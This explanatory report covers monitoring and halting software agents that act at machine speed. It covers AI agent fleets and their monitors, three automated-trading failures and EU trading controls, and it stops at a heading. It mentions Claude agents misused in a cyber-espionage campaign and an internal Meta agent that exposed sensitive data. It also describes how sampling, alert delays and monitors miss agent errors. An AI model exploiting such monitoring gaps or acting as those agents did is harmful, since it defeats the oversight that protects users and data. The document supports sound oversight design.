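# Monitoring and correcting software agents that act faster than people can review

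## What machine speed means and why delay matters

An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include trading programs that buy and sell shares by fixed rules and the automation that starts and stops servers in a cloud data centre. Recent writing often uses the word more narrowly, for software in which a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) decides what to do next and then does it by running code, editing files or sending messages. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, define AI agents as systems that pursue complex goals over time, using outside tools, with "only limited or intermittent human oversight". The wider sense is more useful for asking how to catch mistakes, because trading firms faced this problem years before AI laboratories did. Faulty trading programs ran up large losses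 before anyone could halt them.

A software agent works at machine speed when it acts faster than a person can judge each action. This depends on the reviewer as much as on the software. An agent that takes one step a minute works at machine speed if an expert needs an hour to tell whether each step was right.

The problem has grown as agents have moved from looking things up to taking actions. The share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

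### Records, checks and repairs

Suppose a company tells an agent to delete unused test databases, and the agent deletes a live one that holds customers' orders. The company's engineers need records to find out what happened. A metric is a number that a system reports at regular intervals, such as deletions per minute. It might show a sudden rise, but not which database was deleted. A log is a list of dated entries, one for each event, and would show the time of the deletion and the name of the database. A trace links the records of all the steps an agent took to carry out one request, so an engineer can follow the deletion back to the search that returned the wrong name and the instruction that started the search.

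Snowflake's *Improve AI Performance, Quality and Cost with Agent Observability* (2026), a vendor's announcement of a product for monitoring agents, lists what an agent's trace contains: model calls, data retrievals, tool uses, retries and intermediate outputs. It also explains why an error count makes a poor alarm. An agent can complete a request without any error and still have fetched the wrong information. In the example, the database software would likewise report a successful deletion.

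Observability is how far a system's records let people or programs work out what the system did and why. Full traces provide the most observability but cost the most to store, so some organisations use sampling, keeping records of only a fraction of actions. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network engineers, who may log one packet of data in 1,000. That is plenty for estimating traffic but close to useless for the lost database, since a random sample of one trace in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of missing the relevant one.

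A blocking check is an automatic test that an action must pass before the agent can carry it out. It can prevent an agent from deleting a database, but it has to run quickly, using only the information available at that moment. An after-the-fact monitor is a program that reads records of actions already taken and raises alerts. It runs too late to prevent the first deletion, but it has time to compare many steps and may detect a series of actions that are reasonable individually but harmful together.

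The next steps are to stop the harm and repair the damage. Containment means stopping further harm, for instance by halting the agent or withdrawing its credentials (the passwords and keys that give it access). A kill switch halts an agent or cancels all its pending actions at once. Remediation includes both containment and repair. The repair can be a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier known state. Engineers can restore the order database if the company has a recent copy, and re-enter any orders that arrived since, but halting the agent will not bring the orders back if there is no copy.

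An operating model is the standing arrangement of who or what detects problems, decides what to do, stops the agent and repairs the damage, and within what time. A company has one even if it never wrote it down. If an alert reaches an engineer's inbox at 3 a.m. and waits there until 9 a.m., the company's operating model has a six-hour gap.

### One agent and thirty thousand

A single agent's speed depends on what it has to do before each action. A trading program compares a few numbers with a rule, so it can send many orders within a second. A language-model agent has to process the result of its last step and generate text before it acts again, which usually takes seconds, or longer if it must wait for other software.

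Reports of very high speeds therefore need checking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which attackers used the company's Claude language models for most of the work. The report first gave the attack's speed as "thousands of requests per second". A correction dated 14 November, the day after publication, changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The thousands were a total, not a rate, and the true rate was at least several hundred times lower.

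Even the corrected figure combines the activity of more than one agent. The full report that Anthropic released with the announcement describes instances of Claude working in groups against several targets at a time, with a sustained rate of several operations a second at the peak. A dozen agents could together take three steps a second even if each took only one step every four seconds.

Even three steps a second is too fast for a person to follow, and the attackers did not try. Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours, while people spent two to ten minutes overseeing it. They looked at findings and approved the next stage, but could not have reviewed the individual steps.

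A fleet is many agents that one organisation runs at the same time. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which reported figures the company published that September. An example fleet of 30,000 agents, each taking one action every 10 seconds, would take 3,000 actions a second. The rate per agent is an assumption, not a measurement.

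The real fleet was probably slower than the example fleet. Soni also reports, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that Anthropic counted more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. That is about 373 a second, or one per agent every 80 seconds if both figures cover the same agents, which is about one-eighth of the example fleet's pace. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since the count is a minimum and one "decision" may not equal one action, and it may have narrowed after August because use was growing fast. Rai, citing a company filing in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that the list-price value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, though this doesn't measure the number of agents, since more expensive models also raise the value. Dividing the fleet totals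 below by eight adjusts them to the slower pace and doesn't change any of the conclusions.

If judging an action takes 10 seconds, a reviewer who does nothing else can just about keep up with one agent in the example fleet. Reviewing the whole fleet this way would take 30,000 people on duty at every hour of the day, one for each agent.

### Exposure

Exposure is the number of actions that agents take between the first wrong one and the stop. A short formula gives it:

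exposure = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

The time to detect runs from the first wrong action to the alert. The time to decide runs from the alert to the order to halt, and the time to stop runs from that order until the agents have halted. The rate in the formula is constant. With a total delay of 5 seconds, the example fleet takes 3,000 × 5 = 15,000 actions. With a delay of 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, it takes 5.4 million.

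| Total delay | One agent, one action every 10 seconds | Example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 at most | 15,000 |
| 1 minute | 6 | 180,000 |
| 30 minutes | 180 | 5.4 million |
| 2 hours | 720 | 21.6 million |

Which column applies depends on the fault. If one agent misreads one task, its own rate applies, and half an hour's delay leaves 180 actions to review. If the fault is in something all the agents share, such as a setting, an instruction or the model itself, the whole fleet's rate applies. The same is true when agents spread a plan among themselves, as many did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Most of the 5.4 million actions in the right-hand column may still be harmless, but nobody can tell which ones until someone has sorted them. Exposure therefore also measures how many actions people have to check before they can repair anything.

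Because the formula adds the delays, speeding up one does little if another stays slow. Suppose the 30 minutes consist of 10 to detect the fault, 15 for an engineer to decide and 5 to shut everything down. If the company buys a monitor that raises the alert in one second, exposure falls from 5.4 million actions to about 3.6 million, nearly all of them taken during the engineer's decision and the shutdown. Getting down to 5 seconds means taking the person out of the decision to stop, or at least letting software stop first and a person decide afterwards whether to resume.

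A blocking check goes further because it prevents the actions it catches, but every action has to wait for it. If the check takes one second, each agent in the example fleet needs 11 seconds per action instead of 10, and the fleet slows from 3,000 actions a second to about 2,730. The check also takes computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations in its models' output, which at first added 23% to the computing needed. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on what the light check flagged.

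False alarms are an even greater burden. The false positive rate of a check is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. At a rate of one in 1,000, the check would wrongly flag three of the example fleet's actions every second, or about 260,000 a day. If a person needs a minute to clear each one, 180 people must be clearing them at any given moment. Anthropic's own check, which screens every action before the agent carries it out, blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, according to Soni. At the example fleet's pace, that would be one block every 16 seconds, which about four people could handle at a minute each. The block rate doesn't measure how many bad actions the check let through, and a check that blocks almost nothing will need few reviewers even if it misses many of them.

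The number of actions an agent takes doesn't measure the harm it does, because a few irreversible actions can do more harm than millions of trivial ones. An agent that reads the same file 5 million times wastes some electricity. A single action can be enough to delete the only copy of a database, send money to a stranger or publish a password, and a rollback can't recover the money or make the password secret again. In some cases the harm also keeps growing after the agent has finished. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that in March 2026 exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. The harm in that case depended on how long the data was exposed, not on how many actions the agent took.

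So the formula is a guide to how fast a stop has to be, but people must also judge which actions need the fastest stops. Srikumar and Nguyen argue for monitoring by risk, with heavy checks on an agent that screens loan applications and light ones on an agent that summarises meetings. They write that engineering budgets currently determine the level of monitoring more than risk does. They also consider the objection that companies should limit what agents can do and rely less on monitoring. Such limits reduce the harm each action can cause, which a faster alarm does not. Srikumar and Nguyen answer that limits depend on somebody having foreseen the failure. This seems right, but it is an argument for using both limits and monitoring.

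Any organisation whose agents run at machine speed has three questions to answer, which also apply to every failure in trading, cloud computing or an AI laboratory. What should it record, given that full traces are expensive and samples miss rare events? How should it organise its response so that detecting, deciding and stopping together take seconds where seconds matter? And what can people usefully review?

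The last is the hardest to solve by spending money. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Approving each action in advance is not practical at that volume. Anthropic argues that it also adds friction without necessarily adding safety, in a study summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The company sells agents and would like its customers to face fewer prompts, but the number of actions a fleet takes supports its argument. At August's pace, Anthropic's own agents make something like 225 million decisions a week. Mint reports that the monitor that checks their work afterwards flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and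 that about 50 of the most pressing cases reach a person.

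## Three trading failures and how each was stopped

Regulators have reconstructed some of the worst failures in automated trading almost minute by minute. Three of them were stopped in different ways. In 2010, an exchange's software paused a falling market for five seconds. In 2012, staff at a trading firm took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program. In 2022, a trader at a bank cancelled a mistaken order about 14 minutes after sending it, while two monitoring teams missed it.

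### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices fell sharply on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and rebounded within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated, as did the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Initial data from the staffs of the SEC and CFTC (2010) trace the fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. At 2:00 p.m. the index was 1.78% below the previous day's close. It was 4.35% below it at 2:40 and 8.58% below it between 2:45 and 2:47. In about five minutes it fell nearly as far as it had all day until then.

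The fall centred on a futures contract called the E-mini S&P 500. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed today. The E-mini follows the S&P 500 index, so traders can use it to bet on the whole market or protect themselves against a drop. It trades only on Globex, the electronic platform of the exchange company CME Group.

In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, described the afternoon. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers had trouble finding buyers. One institutional firm then used a trading program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion. Arbitragers, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the price drop to shares. When futures become cheaper than the shares they track, arbitragers buy the futures and sell the shares, which pushes share prices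 down too.

Automatic orders can keep such a fall going. Many traders leave a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell if the price drops to a set level. Suppose the E-mini is at 1,060 and three traders have left stop-loss orders at 1,058, 1,055 and 1,051. A sale that takes the price to 1,058 triggers the first order. If buyers are scarce, that order pushes the price down to 1,055 and triggers the second, which can trigger the third in the same way. The price can drop a long way like this without anyone deciding to sell at that moment.

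CME's software checks for such chains and pauses trading in the contract if stop-loss orders are about to take the price too far. CME calls this function stop logic. At about 2:45 p.m. it paused the E-mini for five seconds. Trading reopened at 1056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen 3.8% to 1097, according to Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate for CME two weeks later.

Five seconds is too short for a person to find out why a market is falling, but a trading program that reacts in a hundredth of a second could react 500 times in that period. According to Duffy, the pause was meant to let liquidity, meaning people and programs willing to trade, come into the market. While trading continues in a falling market, each sale uses up the best remaining offer to buy, so the next seller has to accept less. During a pause, offers to buy can build up, which gives the price more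 support when trading resumes.

The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. CME ran the pause and had an interest in its success, although the regulators' slides also put the start of the rebound at the pause. The price may have been about to turn anyway. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides analysing detailed E-mini trading records, describes a large but brief excess of sellers over buyers among longer-term investors. Opportunistic traders took on the contracts at a much lower price until longer-term buyers stepped in. A price that low would probably have attracted some of those buyers even without a pause.

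The pause stopped trading in the contract for everyone at once, without switching off anyone's program. The software only had to calculate where the price was heading, so nobody had to identify whose orders were to blame or understand the fall before stopping it. Understanding it took months. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings dated 18 May, twelve days after the crash, and full findings dated 30 September, 147 days after it.

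Reconstructing the crash was slow because there were so many messages to review. CME's investigators looked at a period that contained more than 3 million system messages. At 10 seconds a message, one person would need over 8,300 hours to read them all, or about four years of full-time work. The investigators concentrated on participants whose trading was significant in the hour around the crash, and Duffy reported that they found no evidence of improper or illegal activity.

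The dispute over causes was largely about blame. Chilton found no single culprit but treated the 75,000-contract sale as central. *The Flash Crash* concludes that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in large volumes while holding few contracts at any time, were not to blame, because they traded on 6 May as they had on the previous three days. This is good evidence that they didn't start the fall. But traders can still make a fall worse by trading as usual, and the same slides describe them as taking more liquidity than they provided. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and the commissions themselves expressed no view on its conclusions.

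There was more agreement about the remedy. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in all markets, especially the share market, which is split among many exchanges. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton had also called for brief, standardised halts, which he termed "deep breath mechanisms". Pauses alone could not repair the share market. The regulators' slides have a separate item for broken trades, meaning trades that exchanges cancel afterwards.

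CME still pauses contracts automatically. Databento's *Market halts, volatility interrupts, and price bands*, a guide from a seller of market data, describes a CME function called Velocity Logic. When a price moves too far too fast, Velocity Logic returns the contract to the state it is in before the trading session opens, and then trading restarts. The guide gives an example from 9 April 2025.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

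Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm, explains how Knight lost more than $460 million from a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault was in an order router, a program that split large orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg was designed to stop sending child orders when a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, if anyone switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders after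 the parent order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a trading scheme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace the old Power Peg code, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. On a server with the new code, "yes" meant that the order belonged to the new scheme, but on a server with only the old code, it still started Power Peg. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

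At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of Knight's staff emails that referred to the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. If someone had traced the error and fixed the eighth server before the opening, the fault would have created no exposure.

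At 9:30 the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these orders were complete but did not send that information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and still had to deliver.

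Forty-five minutes is 2,700 seconds, so the average rate was

4,000,000 ÷ 2,700 ≈ 1,480 executions a second.

At that rate, a total delay of 5 seconds would have meant an exposure of about 7,400 executions, and a delay of one minute about 89,000. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, though the real rates of trading and loss probably varied. An early stop might also have lost less than these averages suggest, because Knight's trading moved prices and a smaller position would have been easier to sell without moving them further. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

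Senior staff took very little of the 45 minutes to notice that something was wrong. At the opening, they saw a large volume of positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an unfilled order. The account also held positions from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their main risk-monitoring tool showed positions but not the limits on them, and it raised no automatic alerts. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

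The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, to a total of $6.65 billion. At that rate, a check that blocked orders at the $2 million limit would have stopped the router within about a second. A limit that low might also have stopped normal business, but a $200 million limit would still have stopped the router in about 80 seconds. Knight knew how to build such a check, since one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much money.

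Knight's technology team instead looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Undoing the latest change is a common and often good response to a new fault, but here it made things worse because the incoming orders had changed since the earlier software was safe to run. Without the new code to give the flag its new meaning, orders that still carried the flag started Power Peg on those servers as well.

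The exposure formula assumes a constant rate, but here the response to the fault raised that rate. If flagged orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, removing the new code could have increased faulty trading up to eightfold.

Disconnecting the router would have left customers' orders unfilled or forced them to take another route. But Knight was losing an average of $10 million a minute, so disconnecting would have been the better choice after a minute or two, whatever the cause turned out to be. Nobody at Knight had set this out in advance. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

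The trades still stood after the router was stopped, and Knight had to absorb the loss on its positions. This left it short of the capital that regulators require. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, which was small compared with the loss. It was the agency's first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their exchange access. Knight also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, its limits and its response to incidents.

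The firm had already had a less costly warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million at the market open. Knight fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for preventing only an exact repeat, without checking whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

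Ten years later, Citigroup's London securities firm had many of the automatic checks that Knight lacked. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, one of its traders wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of another trade. The order system accepted sizes in either dollars or units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

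The trader did check the size, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in Britain's financial markets. One field on the screen normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable that morning, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader saw the number they expected and continued. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

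At 08:56 the system opened a window with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England body that supervises banks and large investment firms, counts 65 warnings from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 came from soft blocks, which a trader can. The soft block on the total value of the basket had been triggered too, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" was the system's term for the total value.)

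The window let the trader cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and the trader overrode them without scrolling down. A final window then showed the total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". So the length of the list can't be the whole explanation, because the trader also accepted a single wrong number on a short screen.

The trader may have dismissed the warning partly out of habit. After an error in November 2020, another trader on the desk had told the bank that the warning window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. That same year, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides in this order system were appropriate. The bank had no record of how often traders were right to dismiss the window.

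The checks that didn't depend on the trader stopped most of the basket. The FCA gives the following amounts:

| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered in the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

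The trading system did not accept seven of the orders because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, which was more luck than control. The hard blocks applied to each order separately, with a limit of $2 billion or 200 million shares, and nothing capped the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had had a basket cap since 2013. It was $4 billion by the time of the error, and the mistaken basket was 111 times larger. London had a hard block that compared orders sent directly to exchanges with the share's usual daily volume, but it had none for orders passing through its trading algorithms. The FCA concluded that either a basket cap or a volume check on those orders would have kept the entire basket from the market.

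The bank sold only $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled, partly because the algorithm was designed to split each order into small pieces and spread them over the rest of the day. Even so, one index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the start of selling. The bank lost $48 million.

People had several chances to stop the orders sooner. In the first six seconds, the trading system generated 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it, which usually monitored clients' orders, did not escalate them. That desk was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it called other desks and read the news to find out what was causing the fall.

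Another team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its monitoring system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have received. The team emailed the replacement desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. It received no answer and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by chance at 09:07, when they opened a risk report to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected the report to show $1.075 billion of shares owned, but it showed $800 million owed and rising quickly. The trader could spot the problem because they already knew roughly what the report should contain, and the position was wrong in direction as well as size. They went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, three and a half minutes after opening the report.

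Citigroup lowered the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million within three days of the error. After eleven days it added a $4 billion cap on baskets and the missing check on daily volume. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings more serious because it and the bank's own auditors and compliance staff had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls.

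An earlier incident could have shown Citigroup how long its staff took to stop a program. In May 2021 a fault caused its order router to send about 600 orders a second for a single share. An exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's IT support team asked the responsible trading desk for approval and had cancelled the parent order by 14:45, after the router had sent 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, that many orders take just under 30 minutes, so the fault had probably begun about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed. The router sent roughly 650,000 of the orders in the 18 minutes or so between the exchange noticing and the cancellation. Citigroup's own monitors had raised no alert because a software bug had disabled the check that would have triggered it.

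### Why one stop took seconds and the others took minutes

| | E-mini futures, 2010 | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A chain of stop-loss orders about to go off | 97 emails before the market opened | 711 messages in one window |
| Who or what decided to stop | The exchange's software | Staff, while searching for the fault | The trader who had made the error |
| How long the fault or fall ran | About five minutes of steep decline | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
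| Repair | Trading resumed after five seconds; exchanges cancelled some share trades | Knight absorbed a loss of over $460 million | The bank absorbed a loss of $48 million and added the missing limits |

In all three cases, a measurement of the overall result would have justified a stop long before anyone knew the cause. CME's software used the contract's price. Knight could have used the size of its positions, and Citigroup the total value of the basket. These numbers don't reveal a missed server or a wrongly filled field, but that information is needed only to repair the fault, as Knight's staff found when they removed the wrong code.

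Knight's engineers tried to diagnose the fault and stop it at the same time, and the diagnosis delayed stopping it. With a rehearsed rule, such as disconnecting the router whenever unexplained positions pass a fixed amount, staff could have contained the losses first and then searched for the cause. Citigroup required its trader to judge in one click whether hundreds of warnings mattered. A person could have usefully answered a narrower question, such as whether they really meant to sell more than $4 billion of shares. A hard block is safer still if no trader on the desk ever needs to sell that much.

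Automatic stops can do harm when they respond to a false alarm, and how much depends on what they interrupt. If CME pauses a contract without good reason, traders lose five seconds. If a bank cancels a valid basket, someone has to enter it again, perhaps at a worse price. Disconnecting a broker's main router stops thousands of customers' orders. Pressure to loosen a check grows when its false alarms are more disruptive.

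Citigroup had loosened one of its automatic checks two years before its error. The check suspended trading in a share if the price moved more than 5% after an order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff raised the threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed it when markets calmed down. On 2 May 2022, the check suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days after the error.

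## What trading law and the EU AI Act require

Many of the checks that were missing or too loose at Knight and Citigroup are legal requirements in the European Union. EU trading law lists the limits that firms must build into their systems and sets how many seconds a monitor may take to raise an alert. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't specify how fast those people must be able to act.

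The trading rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets out the technical details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. They are still in force in 2026. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains how national regulators should apply them.

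The rules cover algorithmic trading, in which a computer determines at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. According to ESMA, an order is algorithmic if a computer set its price, even if a person clicked to send it. A firm therefore still needs the automatic checks when a trader approves every order.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

A firm must test a trading program away from its live systems, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its use. Before launch, the firm must limit how many financial instruments the program may trade, what orders it may send, how large a position it may build and how many exchanges it may use. The firm must also record any material change to the software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

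Once the program is live, every order must pass several blocking checks called pre-trade controls. A price collar blocks orders outside a set price range. Other checks cap the value of an order and the number of shares in it. An order for 10 million shares at one cent each is worth only $100,000, so it could pass the value cap but would exceed a cap of 1 million shares. Another check limits how many messages the firm sends to an exchange.

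The regulation also requires a limit on how many times a strategy can run automatically. Once a strategy reaches the limit, the system shuts off automatically until a designated staff member turns it back on.

The regulation gives no figures for these limits. Each firm chooses its own, based on its capital, strategy and the risk it is willing to take. A firm can therefore have every check the law requires and still set the limits so high that they almost never block anything. Citigroup's $2 billion limit per order let through most of the orders in the mistaken basket.

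The Nordic flash crash of May 2022, which Citigroup's basket set off, prompted ESMA and national regulators to review firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that practices often differed and were "not always robust". The weaknesses therefore went beyond one bank, but the briefing doesn't give the number of firms that fell short.

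Much of the resulting guidance concerns how easily traders can get past a check. ESMA does not count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, and firms must prevent traders from splitting a blocked order into smaller ones that fit under the limit. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that traders take an active step before continuing, such as re-entering the order's details. Which details they re-enter matters, because Citigroup's trader would probably have typed 58 million into the same wrong field again. If the system had required the total value, the trader would have entered $58 million, which the system could have compared with $444 billion.

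ESMA also expects firms to check both the original order and the smaller child orders, and to keep a running total of the child orders so that a program can't repeat them in a loop. A loop like this caused Knight's losses, and a cap on each child order may not catch one because every order in it can be small. ESMA wants firms to count how often each control is triggered.

### Kill switches and five-second alerts

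A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. The regulation calls this kill functionality. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the others alone. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

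Cancelling pending orders doesn't stop a program from sending new ones, and it can't undo completed trades. At Knight, cancelling orders alone would have achieved little while the router kept replacing them. The regulation therefore also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down a program without disrupting the market. Firms must write down when to use the kill switch and test these arrangements every year.

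While a firm's algorithm is trading, the trader in charge of it and an independent risk team must both monitor it. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent. It also excludes IT departments, because they lack the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. A parallel EU regulation sets the same limit for exchanges and other trading venues, on the grounds that alerts must be close to instantaneous to be effective.

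The five-second deadline covers only detecting a problem and issuing an alert. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", but the rule sets no time limit for deciding how to respond or stopping the trading. A firm can therefore meet the deadline even if nobody reads its alerts. In Citigroup's error, the alerts came within seconds, but the orders stayed active for many minutes.

Pre-trade controls are the only safeguard that works at the speed of the trading program. Even staff who read alerts promptly would be too slow to prevent most of the harm from a fast fault. Knight's router would have completed thousands of trades in the five seconds before an alert arrived, and many more while staff decided what to do.

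The regulation allows far more time for detecting market manipulation, such as placing orders to mislead other traders. The surveillance system has until the start of the next trading day, or until the end of that next day if people are part of the process. Manipulation may be visible only in a pattern of many orders, so a monitor that analyses the whole day's orders has an advantage over one that must respond within seconds.

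Once a year, each firm must assess its algorithms, controls and emergency plans. The risk team writes a report, the internal auditors examine it, senior management approves it, and the firm must correct any weaknesses. The assessment includes a stress test with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months, and a similar test for the volume of trading. These tests cover the controls as well as the trading programs. They could have revealed that Knight's risk-monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy. A yearly review should also catch a threshold that staff loosened in a crisis and forgot to restore, as happened at Citigroup, but only if someone checks individual settings.

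### Records and clocks

A fault in a program can also make its log wrong, so EU firms must compare their trading logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing firms, which handle payment and delivery after a trade. They must do this comparison, called reconciliation, in real time where the other parties supply their data in real time. They must also be able to calculate at any moment how much they stand to lose on their outstanding positions.

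High-frequency traders have additional duties. Part of the legal definition is a high message rate, which a companion regulation, 2017/565, sets at an average of at least two messages a second in any single instrument, or four a second across all instruments on one exchange. Messages include new orders, changes and cancellations. Two a second is slow for a computer but adds up to 61,200 messages over a trading day of eight and a half hours. These firms must keep records of every order they place, including the ones they cancel, rather than just a sample.

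Complete records from several firms are useful only if investigators can put them in the right order, which requires accurate clocks. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of UTC, the world's reference time, and to record times to a tenth of a microsecond. The clocks of firms that trade by voice may be off by up to a second. The new regulation, 2025/1155, replaced the previous clock rules on 2 March 2026, according to *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*, a notice from the law firm A&O Shearman.

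Suppose firm A sends an order at time 0 and firm B sends one 100 microseconds later. A's clock is 80 microseconds fast, so A records its order at 80 microseconds. B's clock is 80 microseconds slow, so B records its order at 20 microseconds. The combined logs show B acting first, even though both clocks are within the legal limit, which allows two clocks to differ by up to 200 microseconds. An investigator who relied on these logs might conclude that A had reacted to B.

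Looser clocks would make this problem much worse. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025), the main text of the clock rules, notes that an exchange may receive several thousand orders a second. At 5,000 a second, the average gap between orders is 200 microseconds, which is the most that two lawful high-frequency clocks can differ. If each clock could be off by a second, the two could differ by two seconds. Investigators could not tell from timestamps alone where any of the roughly 10,000 orders in that interval belonged in the sequence, so they could no longer tell whether a program had caused a price fall or responded to one.

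A counter is enough to record the order of events within a single computer. Synchronised clocks matter when events occur at different firms or exchanges, as in the flash crash, when the fall in prices spread from futures to shares. Firms must also document exactly where in their systems they apply the timestamp, because an order may wait between the program that creates it and the network connection that sends it.

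### The American rules

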